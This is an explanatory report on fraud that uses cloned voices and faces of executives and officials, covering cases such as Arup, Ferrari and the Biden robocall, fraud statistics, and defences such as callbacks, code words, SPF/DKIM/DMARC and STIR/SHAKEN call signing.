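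## Cloned voices and faces of officials and executives

A forged newspaper page has to convince readers that it comes from the newspaper. A cloned voice can fool even someone who knows the speaker, and an employee who hears the boss's voice rarely wonders who is calling. The clone's realism also lends the caller the speaker's credibility, so a better likeness makes the caller's claim to be that person more believable.

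Better voice cloning makes a familiar voice weaker proof of identity. Suppose, with invented figures, that an accounts clerk at a water company sometimes gets calls in the director's name asking for an unusual payment, and that one in ten comes from an impostor. The real director sounds right to the clerk 99% of the time. If an impostor doing an impression sounds right 2% of the time, only about 0.2% of the calls that sound right are fraudulent. If the impostor uses a clone that sounds right 80% of the time, the figure is about 8%. That is close to the 10% the clerk would assume before hearing the voice, so the voice is almost useless as evidence, however carefully the clerk listens.

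A cloned voice or face doesn't change the other things a clerk could notice, such as the phone number, the timing or the oddness of the request. A fraudster has to deal with those in other ways, such as using a meeting the victim expects, a plausible contact name, urgency, secrecy and the rank of the person who seems to be asking.

### The video call at Arup

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer (CFO) in the UK. He then joined a video call with what looked like the CFO and other colleagues. Over about a week he made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five bank accounts, according to the South China Morning Post. Police said that everyone else on the call was fake and that the fraudsters had built the impersonations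 from YouTube footage (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024).

The Arup employee was suspicious of the supposed CFO's message at first, but put his doubts aside and followed the instructions he got from the same supposed CFO on a video call (Fortune, 2024). This makes Arup the best documented case for the importance of realism. But the call also included several colleagues who seemed to accept the request, so we can't tell from this case whether the realistic likenesses or the colleagues' apparent agreement mattered more.

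The supposed secrecy of the deal also helped the fraudsters, because it explained why nobody else in the office had heard of it and discouraged the employee from asking. The CFO's rank made it awkward to refuse. Arup said that nobody had compromised its internal systems, so the fraudsters apparently worked from outside, without taking over a real account. They had a week in which a single call to London could have stopped them. According to Dezeen, the employee discovered the fraud only when he raised the matter with headquarters. Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m* reported that Arup confirmed the case and acknowledged the use of "fake voices and images".

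### A display name on Signal

The impersonation of Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, relied less on cloning. In mid-June 2025, an impostor opened an account on the messaging app Signal with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov and contacted at least three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* reports that the impostor left voicemails for at least two of them and texted one person an invitation to talk on Signal.

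The display name looked like an official email address but wasn't a working one, as ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted. Signal users choose their own display names, so the impostor had only to type it. The two sides exchanged no email, so the checks that mail systems run on a sender's domain did not apply. A recipient who knew that state.gov belongs to the State Department could have mistaken the name for evidence that the account was genuine.

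The cloned voice was easy to pass off because the recipient of a voicemail can't ask questions. An official who gets a short message from a very senior colleague has little to judge it by except the voice and the name. Up to three of the five recipients may never have heard the voice.

The State Department suspected that the impostor wanted information or access to accounts rather than money, according to Capital Brief. The department's 3 July cable warned all US embassies and consulates and mentioned possible impersonation of other officials (Fortune, 2025). The department had not identified the impostor, and nobody has publicly confirmed that any of the five targets gave the impostor anything.

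### The chief executive and the lawyer

The strongest comparable case of 2026 is a US prosecution over a series of frauds that closely resemble the one at Arup. In November, prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit, whom they accuse of taking about $129 million from companies between July 2024 and February 2026. Police arrested all three in Spain or the UK. They await extradition, and no court has tested the allegations. Heaton (2026), in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, notes that Sheetrit's lawyers deny the charges.

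ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) sets out the alleged method:

1. An accounts employee gets an email, apparently from the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential transaction.
2. The group arranges a phone or video call, in which AI imitates the chief executive's voice and sometimes face.
3. The supposed chief executive refers the employee to a lawyer at a major firm, whom a member of the group plays.
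4. The supposed lawyer tells the employee to send large payments to accounts around the world, and the group converts the money into cryptocurrency.

Brinsa points out in *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* that the group generally used the names of real lawyers at real firms, so an employee who searched for the name would find that the person existed. The voice hardly needed to match, because the employee had presumably never heard the lawyer speak. Soall allegedly posed mainly as lawyers from the UK, working from a handwritten script. The lawyer's credibility came from the name, the firm and the chief executive's introduction. The clone was therefore useful mainly at the start, where it made a second, much simpler impersonation believable.

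The fake lawyer also seemed to be an independent source who knew about the deal. If an employee tried to check by asking whether anyone else had signed the confidentiality agreement, the lawyer was scripted to reply that the chief executive had expected the question and that nobody had signed yet. After that, talking to a colleague about the deal would have felt like disobeying the boss.

ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) reports losses at six victims that add up to about $31.9 million. The largest was $11.6 million, at a British financial technology company, and the others were at two hospital systems, a bank, a mutual fund company and a pet food maker. If these six are typical, the total of $129 million implies about 24 victims. A fraud on this scale doesn't need a fake that convinces most people. Prosecutors say the group targeted thousands of companies, so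 its success rate may have been around 1% or lower.

In October 2024, the group also allegedly persuaded an employee of a New York investment bank to authorise a payment of about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped it. The indictment doesn't include the reason, though the employee had already accepted the fake, so the payment was stopped by someone who hadn't been on the call. A month later, a Rhode Island bank lost $2.7 million in the same way.

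### Attempts that failed

In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, about a confidential deal. The sender told him to expect a confidentiality agreement from a lawyer, claimed that Italy's market regulator already knew, and asked for "utmost discretion". The Star's *Ferrari narrowly dodges deepfake scam simulating deal-hungry CEO* (2024) notes that the messages came from an unfamiliar number with a different profile picture.

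In the live phone call that followed, the voice had Vigna's southern Italian accent, but the executive noticed a faint mechanical intonation. He said he needed to identify the caller and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up. This account, in Fortune (2024), comes from unnamed people familiar with the call, and Ferrari declined to comment.

The flaw in the voice deepened the executive's suspicion. A better clone might have removed that clue, but it wouldn't have given the caller the title of the book. The question also meant that the executive didn't have to decide whether the voice was synthetic. The real Vigna could have answered immediately, and a human impressionist would also have failed.

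Two months earlier, news had emerged of an attempted fraud at the advertising group WPP. Fraudsters set up a WhatsApp account with a public photograph of the chief executive, Mark Read, and used it to arrange a Microsoft Teams meeting with a senior colleague. TechInformed reports that they used a clone of Read's voice with YouTube footage of him, and impersonated him in the meeting's chat window. They asked the colleague to set up a new business, hoping to get money and personal details. Read told senior staff that the attempt had failed. What made the colleague doubt the request is less clear than in the Ferrari case.

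| Case | What the clone supplied | What the setting supplied | What exposed or stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arup | Voices and faces of the CFO and colleagues | Earlier message, secrecy, rank | Contact with headquarters, after the money had gone |
| Rubio | Voice in at least two voicemails | Display name like an official address, rank | Not public |
| CEO and lawyer (alleged) | The chief executive's voice, sometimes face | Confidentiality agreement, real lawyers' names, script | At one bank, the back office |
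| Ferrari | The chief executive's voice and accent | Secret deal, claim that a regulator knew | A question about a book |
| WPP | The chief executive's voice | WhatsApp photograph, Teams meeting | Not clear |

The scams targeting Arup and Ferrari and the alleged scheme involving fake lawyers all used a secret deal as the pretext. Secrecy gives the victim a reason for an odd request and makes them reluctant to check it. These cases may not be typical, though, because many companies that lost money or caught an attempt never said so publicly.

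### Public figures in scam adverts

Fraudsters also use cloned faces to deceive people who have never met the person shown. In June 2026, posts on X showed AI-generated scenes of Nigel Farage, leader of the Reform UK party, attacking Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England. *Starmer: X is responsible for fake Farage and Bailey fight images* (Alencar, 2026) describes pictures of Farage shouting at Bailey, throwing water over him and punching him on a blurry imitation of the set of *Question Time*, the BBC's political debate programme. The posts came from anonymous profiles, and Full Fact found 100 of them. The Lead's *The Farage v Bank of England scam* traced them to an advertising campaign for cryptocurrency scams.

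IBTimes UK's *Nigel Farage Slams Deepfake X Ads* (2026) reports that the adverts led to websites that imitated news pages and promoted bogus investments. The fake fight, in which Farage threw a glass of water, attracted attention but gave viewers no reason to invest, and nobody thought that he had sent the advert. The BBC setting, like the logos on forged broadcasts, suggested that a reliable organisation had reported the fight, and the forged news page could then be used to persuade people to invest.

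The two men had publicly disagreed over the past year about the Bank's sales of government bonds and its plans to regulate stablecoins, a type of digital currency. These disagreements made the scene slightly plausible and connected it with money. Farage called the videos "bizarre", and Bailey said their makers had designed them to exploit the public, especially vulnerable people.

Stopping adverts like these is mostly up to the platform. Keir Starmer's spokesman said technology companies had a responsibility to tackle them. The people shown can disown the pictures, as both did, but they cannot reach everyone who has already seen one.

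### How much money, and how much AI

Fraud statistics show that most impersonation doesn't depend on cloned voices or faces, or at least that victims don't notice them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), the US consumer protection agency, received over a million reports of imposter scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion, up by nearly 20% in a year. *Imposter Scams Led Fraud Reports to the FTC for Fifth Straight Year* (Agostino, 2026) attributes $1 billion of the losses to people posing as businesses, often banks, and $920 million to people posing as government bodies. Most reports involved no loss. Reports of government impersonation rose by 40%, partly because of text messages demanding payment for overdue road tolls, which need a familiar name but no face or voice.

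Total fraud losses that consumers reported to the FTC rose faster, by about 25% to roughly $16 billion. Imposter scams made up about a fifth of that. They were the most commonly reported type of fraud, but investment scams cost more, at $7.9 billion, according to the FTC's testimony to Congress.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) covers businesses as well as individuals. For 2025 it recorded $797.9 million in losses to government impersonation and about $3 billion to business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive, supplier or other trusted contact to get a payment sent or redirected. The FTC and FBI figures overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice. Both also depend on victims' reports.

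In its report for 2025, the FBI counted complaints involving AI separately for the first time. It received 22,364, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. That is 2% of all complaints and about 4% of all losses, based on the totals in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

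| FBI category, 2025 | All losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | Nearly $21 billion | $893 million | About 4% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | About 7% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30 million | About 1% |

PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that analysts counted a complaint as involving AI only if the person who filed it mentioned AI. This probably misses many cases, because victims who never realised that a voice was cloned had no reason to mention AI, and this happens more often with better clones. The FBI acknowledges that the count may be too low. Some complaints may also be wrongly included, because victims may mistakenly blame AI or mention it only because the fake investment was in an AI company.

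The Manhattan case gives a rough idea of the undercount. Spread evenly over 20 months, the alleged $129 million comes to about $77 million a year, more than twice the $30 million that the FBI attributed to AI in all business email compromise in 2025. Some victims were outside the US and others may not have complained to the FBI, so the comparison is loose. But even if the true figure were ten times the FBI's, about 90% of business email compromise losses would still have happened without AI.

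Most of the harm in this kind of fraud comes from the target's trust in the person being impersonated, as it did before good clones existed. According to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, the FBI notes that people have manipulated audio and video for decades. Cloning matters most where the target would otherwise have hesitated, as at Arup, or where a company's only safeguard is recognizing the boss's voice.

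### Checks that work however good the fake is

Trying to spot fakes is becoming a poor defense. *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) reports the UK government's view that there is no failsafe way to tell whether content was made by AI. But the clerk at the water company only needs to know whether the director wants the payment, and can find that out without examining the call.

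The simplest check is to hang up and ring the director on a number already in the company's records. If the director has never heard of the payment, the fraud fails, however convincing the clone was. Suppose that, in the earlier example, an impostor could intercept the return call 1% of the time. With a clone that sounds right 80% of the time, adding the return call cuts the risk that an approved payment is fraudulent from about 8% to 0.09%. With a perfect clone the risk would be 0.11%, so perfecting the clone barely helps the fraudster.

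Calling back also works against a spoofed caller number, because spoofing changes only the number an incoming call displays. When the clerk dials that number, the network connects the call to whoever holds it. This fails if somebody has taken over the number, as the intruder did with the phone number linked to the SEC's account on X. Replying by email or chat is worse, since the fraudster may be reading that account.

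A callback number has to come from a source the caller couldn't influence. In the alleged Manhattan scheme, an employee who called the lawyer using the contact details supplied would have reached the fraudsters. Looking up the law firm's main number and asking for the lawyer by name would probably have exposed the scheme, because it used the names of real lawyers, who could have said they weren't involved. The FTC similarly advises consumers who receive toll messages to contact the toll agency through a phone number or website they know is real, not the one in the text.

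Asking for a video call is a weaker check than ringing a number on file, because the impostor can fake the video too. The US Department of Justice alleges that managers at the American subsidiary of a telecommunications company kept a departed employee on the payroll for nearly five years and collected his salary. When the human resources department in Malaysia asked for an exit interview, the managers allegedly recruited an impostor, who used an AI program to appear with the employee's face when the department asked for video. Ringing the number on file might not have helped either, since the managers allegedly controlled the subsidiary's records.

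**Code words.** A clone can copy a person's voice from public recordings, but the recordings don't contain what two people have told each other in private, which is why a code word works and why Ferrari's question did. An improvised question needs no preparation, but both people have to remember the same private detail, and an attacker who has read their messages might know it too. Agreeing on a code word face to face avoids that risk. The person receiving the call must ask for the word, never say it first, and should replace it after each use in case someone was listening. Challenging a superior also takes some nerve, and is easier if the superior has asked people to do it.

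A second approver can protect a company even when the first employee has believed the caller. If a fraudster can fool any one employee 20% of the time, and the two employees judge the request independently, both will approve it only 4% of the time. But if the second employee only asks the first whether they spoke to the CFO, the first will honestly say yes, and the risk stays close to 20%. The second approver should confirm the request and the receiving account using details that the caller didn't supply.

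The fake colleagues at Arup and the fake lawyer both appeared to offer a second opinion, which the victims accepted because it came through the same deception. At the New York bank, the fraudsters couldn't interfere with the extra check. These checks slow genuine payments, so a company might reserve the strictest ones for large sums and new recipients, as long as fraudsters can't avoid them by splitting the total into smaller transfers.

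Impersonators demand secrecy and urgency to get employees to skip these checks, so the rules need to apply to the chief executive as well. Brinsa adds that the company should support employees who delay a payment to check it, even if the caller turns out to be the real boss. Otherwise, the employees with the most to lose from annoying a superior have to choose between following the rule and avoiding conflict.

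A second approver wouldn't have helped the officials who heard from the fake Rubio, because one person can give away information or a login code in a single message. They could have called the State Department or the local US embassy on a number they already had. People who saw the Farage advert had no payments department or director to call, but they could have typed in the BBC's web address and looked for the story there instead of following the advert's link.

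## Checking who sent an email or placed a call

A clerk can check that a call really came from the director by hanging up and ringing the director back. Mail providers and telephone companies try to do part of this checking automatically, before a message or call arrives. They had to add these checks late because the original systems let senders fill in their own details. The protocol that carries email between servers dates from 1982 and has no built-in way to establish who sent a message. Telephone networks passed on whatever number the caller's equipment supplied.

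### How a mail server checks a domain

An email has two sender addresses, and a forger can write anything in either. The reader sees the address in the "From" line. Mail servers use the other, the return address, to send back messages they can't deliver.

The checks rely on the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory, where domain owners publish information about their domains. Outsiders can't normally change those entries, so a mail server can treat them as coming from the owner.

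The oldest check is the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), introduced in 2003. A domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and a receiving server checks whether the server contacting it is on the list. The owner also chooses the result for servers not on the list, which can be a definite "fail", a "softfail" or a neutral result (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2025, *Lazy Gatekeepers*). SPF checks only the return address, so a fraudster can put their own domain there, pass the check, and still write a bank's address in the "From" line.

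With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server signs each message with a private key, and the domain's owner publishes the matching public key in the domain's DNS records. Because the key's location in the DNS links it to the domain, DKIM needs no certificate authority, and a valid signature links the message to that domain. But a fraudster can sign with the key of a domain they own, and DKIM alone doesn't require that domain to match the one in the "From" line.

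DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) closes this gap by passing a message only if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain belonging to the same organisation as the sender domain the reader sees. The domain's owner also publishes a policy for messages that fail: "none" (take no special action), "quarantine" (treat as suspicious, usually by moving to the spam folder) or "reject". Receiving servers can send the owner reports showing who is sending mail in the domain's name.

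A "reject" policy can block genuine mail that has been forwarded. When a university forwards the bank's email to a former student's private account, the message arrives from the university's server, which isn't on the bank's list, so SPF fails. A mailing list that adds a footer alters the message, which usually breaks the DKIM signature as well. An owner might therefore start with "none", read the reports, and switch to "reject" once the genuine mail passes.

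### Three messages from a bank

Suppose a bank owns the domain harbourbank.example, has set up SPF and DKIM correctly, and has a DMARC policy of "reject". A customer gets three fraudulent emails asking them to confirm a payment.

In the first case, the fraudster writes the bank's exact address in the "From" line. The fraudster's server isn't on the bank's SPF list and doesn't have the bank's private key. The fraudster could pass SPF or DKIM by using their own domain in the return address or signature, but DMARC would still fail because that domain doesn't match the bank's. The customer's mail provider should refuse the message.

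The second comes from harbour-bank.example, a lookalike domain that the fraudster registered the day before. The fraudster can publish an SPF list, a DKIM key and a DMARC policy for it, just as the bank did for its own domain, so all three checks pass.

In the third case, the fraudster has stolen a bank employee's password and writes from the employee's mailbox. The bank's own server sends and signs the message, so all three checks pass again. This time, even a customer who reads the address carefully can't discover the fraud from it.

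Sender authentication stops only the first message. That still helps the customer, who can rely on the bank's exact address unless somebody has broken into the bank's systems. It also pushes fraudsters towards lookalike domains. A careful reader may notice these, a spam filter can flag them because they are new, and the authorities can seize them, as they did with the cloned newspapers.

Many readers never see the domain, though. Veit, Mossano and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails*, note that the sender can freely choose the name shown beside the address, and that some mail programs display only the name. A fraudster can then appear as "Harbour Bank" while writing from an unrelated domain that passes every check. Fraudsters also misuse genuine notification services. For example, a file-sharing company may let users add a note to the email that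 invites somebody to view a document, so a fraudster can put their own message in an email the company really sent. The paper describes how these techniques work but does not measure how often they succeed.

### Gaps in the records

The first message fails only if the bank has set things up properly, and many domain owners haven't. Czybik and colleagues checked 12.8 million domains between January and May 2023 and found SPF records for 56.5% of them, and for 60.2% of the million most popular. A similar study of popular domains in 2014 found about 37%. Some domains without a record probably never send mail, but a forger can still use their names, so their owners should publish a record saying that no server may send for them.

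Only 2.9% of the records had errors or ineffective rules. More often, the records were too permissive, with 34.7% of the domains allowing more than 100,000 internet addresses to send their mail. An outsider may be able to get hold of one of these addresses, because a domain owner who uses a large hosting company may approve the company's whole range, which other customers share. Czybik and colleagues showed in a case study that such records make forgery easier. Such records also weaken DMARC, because a message can pass it on SPF alone. If the invented bank had such a record, a fraudster with an address in the approved range could get even the first message through.

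The researchers emailed 111,951 operators about faulty records. Two weeks later, 3.3% of the records had been corrected. These figures predate the rules that Google and Yahoo introduced in 2024, so adoption is probably higher now.

### The bulk-sender rules

Google and Yahoo announced in October 2023 that they would require large senders to authenticate their mail. Google's rules took effect in February 2024 and apply to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says that these senders need SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record, and that the domain in the "From" line must match the domain used for at least one of SPF and DKIM. They must also make it easy to unsubscribe and keep their rate of spam reports below 0.3%. A sender who reaches the 5,000 threshold even once permanently counts as a bulk sender.

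Google later published figures on the effect, which Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* repeats from a Forbes article. Valimail sells DMARC services, so it has an interest in the subject. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, there were 265 billion fewer such messages in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. If the 65% and the 265 billion describe the same change, the total fell from about 408 billion to 143 billion, or roughly one unauthenticated message per week for each of Gmail's 2.5 billion users.

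Kumaran (2023) reported in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received fell by 75% after Google began requiring some form of authentication in 2022.

In November 2025, Google began to step up enforcement, including temporary and permanent rejection of messages that break the rules. It expects to eventually require the "From" domain to match both SPF and DKIM. Microsoft also enforces SPF, according to Czybik and colleagues.

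A 65% drop in unauthenticated mail doesn't show that email fraud fell by a similar amount, because an unauthenticated message is often just a newsletter from a badly configured server. Suppose that 1,000 unauthenticated messages arrive, of which 900 are legitimate and 100 are forgeries. If the new rules lead the senders of 650 legitimate messages to fix their settings, unauthenticated mail falls by 65% but all 100 forgeries still arrive.

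The change would still be useful in that example. Before the rules, blocking all unauthenticated mail would have lost 900 honest messages to stop 100 forgeries. Now it would lose 250 honest messages, so the mail provider could be much stricter. But the forgers can respond by registering lookalike domains and authenticating those. The number of unauthenticated messages would then fall further without any reduction in fraud.

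The rules also don't cover much of the most expensive fraud. Someone impersonating a chief executive to one accounts clerk sends a handful of messages, far fewer than 5,000 a day. The clerk probably has a work account, and Google's requirements don't apply to mail sent to its business customers. The FBI still recorded billions of dollars in losses to business email compromise in 2025, the year after the rules began.

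Finally, senders can meet the rules with a DMARC policy of "none", which doesn't tell receiving mail systems to block forged mail. Valimail counted 2.5 million domains that newly adopted authentication or DMARC records in the first 60 days of 2024, but says most email marketers chose "none" and did not request reports. A company that does this meets Google's requirements without learning who is forging its address. Google may still reject or filter mail that fails DMARC because it also uses other evidence, but a forger is more likely to succeed than against a domain with a "reject" policy.

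### Signed telephone calls

Telephone companies couldn't ban callers outright from showing a number other than their own, because some have honest reasons to do so, such as a business that wants every outgoing call to show its main number. In the United States, the companies instead attach a signed statement to the call about how well they know the caller. This system is called STIR/SHAKEN (Secure Telephone Identity Revisited and Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, required most companies to have it working on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021.

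A signed call works like this:

1. The originating company, which puts the call onto the network, decides on an attestation level (A, B or C).
2. It writes the caller's number, the level and its own identity into a small file called a token. It signs the token with its private key and attaches it to the message that sets up the call, along with the location of its public key.
3. Any companies in between pass the token along with the call.
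4. The recipient's company fetches the key and checks the signature. It can then use the level, together with other information such as calling patterns, to decide whether to connect the call, label it as suspicious or block it.

The public keys come with certificates, as they do for websites. Eleven approved authorities issue the certificates, and a governing body sets the conditions for getting one and can withdraw a company's right to sign. A valid signature therefore shows which telephone company vouched for the call, which also helps investigators trace bad calls.

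FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) sets out the three levels as the industry standard defines them.

| Level | Did the signing company put the call onto the network? | Does it know its customer? | Has it verified the customer's link to the number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, full | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B, partial | Yes | Yes | No |
| C, gateway | Not as a rule; typical of calls arriving from abroad | No | No |

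An A-level attestation means only that the caller is allowed to use the number. It doesn't include the caller's name or establish that the caller is honest. The three bank emails have close telephone equivalents, with similar results.

| Deception | Email checks | Correct telephone attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Forged exact address or number | DMARC fails | B or C |
| Fraudster's own lookalike domain, or own number with a false introduction | Everything passes | A |
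| Hijacked mailbox or phone number | Everything passes | A |

The takeover of the phone number linked to the SEC's X account belongs in the last row, because the network would have registered the intruder's calls as coming from the right phone.

Even in the first row, the telephone check is weaker than the email check, for two reasons. First, a grade of B or C doesn't mean that a call is spoofed. The telephone company may just lack information, as it does with most calls from abroad, so blocking everything below A would cut off many genuine callers. Second, the institution being impersonated generally has no say in the grade. A bank publishes the rules for its own email domain, and other people's mail servers can apply them. But when somebody forges the bank's telephone number, the forger's telephone company assigns the grade, and that company may be careless or dishonest. The main exception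 is a list of numbers that should never appear on outgoing calls, which helps only with numbers the bank uses solely to receive calls.

### The New Hampshire call

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, people in the state received a recorded call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. The voice called the Republicans' efforts "a bunch of malarkey" and told people to save their vote for November, saying that voting on Tuesday would only help elect Donald Trump. People who vote in a primary can still vote in November.

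The displayed number belonged to the household of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. She was treasurer of a group urging Democrats to write Biden's name on the ballot, the opposite of what the call asked them to do. Neither she nor her spouse was involved in the call.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted responsibility. He had hired Voice Broadcasting, which used the equipment of a related company, Life Corp. Life Corp passed calls to Lingo Telecom, which put many of them onto the public network. Life Corp reported 9,581 calls. Lingo's records showed 3,978 of them, and Lingo had given all of these an A.

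Lingo first told the FCC that its equipment had done this inadvertently, then later said it had verified the number through its contract with Life. Its evidence was a one-page checkbox form, dated July 2021, in which Life promised to identify its customers and to have a verified link to whatever numbers they used. The form didn't mention the number, and Lingo did nothing else to check it. Under the standard's definitions, the calls should have received a B at most, since Lingo knew Life but had no evidence connecting Life to the number.

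The FCC concluded that the A's had made other companies less likely to block the calls or flag them as suspicious. It is hard to say how many would have been stopped with a B, because a B doesn't trigger automatic blocking. The exact number of calls is also uncertain. Shortly before the FCC published its case, Lingo said that it had signed 13,235 calls from Life with that caller ID, which is more than Life's total for the whole campaign. The FCC had no time to check this.

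### Penalties and effect on voters

On 6 February, 16 days after the calls, the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls and told other companies that they could cut Lingo off if it didn't. The same month, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the main US law on automated calls, so the law's restrictions and penalties apply to them.

In May 2024, the FCC proposed a $2 million fine against Lingo. This was $1,000 for each of the 2,000 calls the FCC had verified, although the law allowed up to $24,496 per violation, or about $49 million in all. The FCC described the enforcement action as the first of its kind and announced separate proceedings against Kramer for spoofing the number (FCC, 2024). Both cases were still allegations, and the companies and Kramer had a right to respond before the FCC set any final penalty.

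Nobody has shown that the calls lowered turnout. The FCC's case against Lingo didn't depend on whether they did, because the offence was signing the calls wrongly. Any drop would be hard to detect. If all 9,581 calls had reached different people who were planning to vote, and one in 20 had stayed at home because of them, the primary would have lost about 480 votes. But many of the calls must have reached voicemail or people who weren't going to vote. The calls may also have made some recipients more likely to vote. Kramer told investigators that anyone the call offended "probably [had] more motivation to vote".

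In *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks* (2024), Starks, then an FCC commissioner, argued that the danger came from the combination of an easily made voice clone and improperly graded calls. He noted that the cloned recording took publicly available software, an acquaintance's help and $150. He thought that the calls might have had less impact without such an easy clone, and that Lingo could have limited the consequences by grading them properly. He also acknowledged that voter suppression by robocall is older than voice cloning. The FCC had fined the people behind a 2020 scheme more than $5 million.

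The voice and the number probably served different purposes. Voters would listen to Biden and not, as Starks says, to Kramer, so the voice gave the message Biden's credibility. Few recipients can have recognised a local politician's number, but it may have looked like an ordinary local call and encouraged them to pick up. The number also hid Kramer and made the wrong person look responsible. STIR/SHAKEN could only have addressed the false number. If Kramer had used a number he was entitled to, Lingo could properly have given calls with the same recording an A.

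### How much of the network works in 2026

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls still had a signature when they arrived. This was the highest share in its data, up from 38.0% in September 2025 and 44.4% in December. TransNexus sells call authentication software and counts calls received by hundreds of telephone companies that use it, so its figures describe its customers rather than the whole country.

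In August 2026, 33.8% of arriving calls had an A attestation, 5.7% a B and 8.0% a C. These add up to 47.5%, and TransNexus doesn't account for the remaining signed calls, another 7% of arriving calls.

The grades give some information about whether a call is a robocall. TransNexus's software classified 1.6% of the A-level calls as robocalls, compared with 3.8% of the B-level calls and 7.8% of the C-level calls. But there were so many A-level calls that they still made up about 40% of the robocalls with a grade. Some robocalls are also legal, such as a pharmacy's automated reminders.

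In August, the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among the calls they signed gave the top grade, A, to 71% of their signed calls and a C to 27%. The A share was lower than the 89.4% TransNexus found in September 2025 and the 88.1% it found that December. The drop may not mean that any company improved, since the ten companies can change from month to month.

Evidence about calls that impersonate well-known firms is more worrying. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) cites an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half were graded A or B. Only the A's were certainly wrong, because a phone company that gives a B isn't vouching for the number, and a B can be the correct grade for a spoofed call. Numeracle, a company that verifies callers' identities,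 told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls had an A.

Calls from invalid numbers should never get an A. Transaction Network Services (TNS), which analyses calls for telephone companies, found that in the first half of 2025 some of the largest companies gave an A to about 8% of these calls, and smaller companies gave one to 57%.

### Where the signatures get lost

Much of the telephone network still runs on older switching equipment that can't carry the token. A signed call that passes through this equipment loses its signature, so the recipient's phone company can't tell it from an unsigned call.

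This explains most of the difference between large and small companies. TNS (2026) found that 85% of the traffic between seven of the largest US carriers was signed in 2025, and 93% of the signed traffic had an A. Only 17.5% of the traffic between smaller carriers was signed. TNS sells a service that moves small carriers to newer networks, so it benefits from this finding, but the FCC gives the same explanation. The FCC also suspects that some companies deliberately send calls through older networks to remove the signatures.

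In 2025, the FCC proposed that companies with older networks either convert them within two years or adopt another way of authenticating calls, according to *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*. One such method sends the token separately over the internet while the call travels through the old equipment. AT&T opposed the proposal, arguing that the industry is already working to abandon the old networks (Dreid, 2026, *AT&T Says Robocall Call ID Fixes Must Focus On IP Networks*). If the conversion happens on time, money spent on authenticating the old networks would soon be wasted, but if it doesn't, fraudsters will keep using the unauthenticated networks.

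Complete coverage wouldn't stop every fraudulent call. TNS describes fraudsters who use devices filled with SIM cards to place calls from inside a mobile company's own network. Because the calls come from its own subscribers' numbers, the company gives them an A.

### What the FCC wants to change

Americans received just over 4.25 billion robocalls in June 2026, according to *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) by YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app. The FCC has responded with a long series of measures, most of which were still proposals when it announced them.

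| Date | Measure | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Show a verified caller name whenever a phone indicates an A | Proposed |
| December 2025 | Stricter certification for internet-calling companies with direct access to phone numbers | Adopted |
| April 2026 | Minimum checks on new and renewing customers' identities | Proposed |
| May 2026 | Detailed rules for awarding A, B and C, and for vetting the companies that pass on calls | Proposed |
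| September 2026 | Public scorecard of companies' efforts against robocalls | Open for comment |
| November 2026 | Several Chinese telecoms companies lose direct access to US phone numbers | Adopted |

The May 2026 proposals deal most directly with what went wrong in New Hampshire. The industry standard largely lets each company decide what counts as a customer's right to a number, and the FCC thinks some have been too lenient. Under its proposal, a general promise like the one on Life's form would no longer count. A company could give an A if it had itself assigned the number to the customer. If another company had assigned the number, the customer could get a "delegate certificate" from that company and present it to whoever places the call. This would make the telephone system a little more like email, because the authority to use a number would come from whoever controls it.

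Kramer couldn't have obtained such a certificate for the politician's number. But Lingo could still have sent the calls with a B attestation, and the recipients' phone companies would have had to decide how to handle them.

The FCC also wants to forbid companies from selling higher grades or lowering a customer's grade as punishment. It has asked whether either practice is common. Some companies may give calls a lower grade than they deserve, because a C attracts less scrutiny to the company that signed the call. Another proposal would make the company that deals directly with the caller responsible for choosing the grade. Now, a reseller of network capacity may know the caller, while the company that signs the call knows only the reseller.

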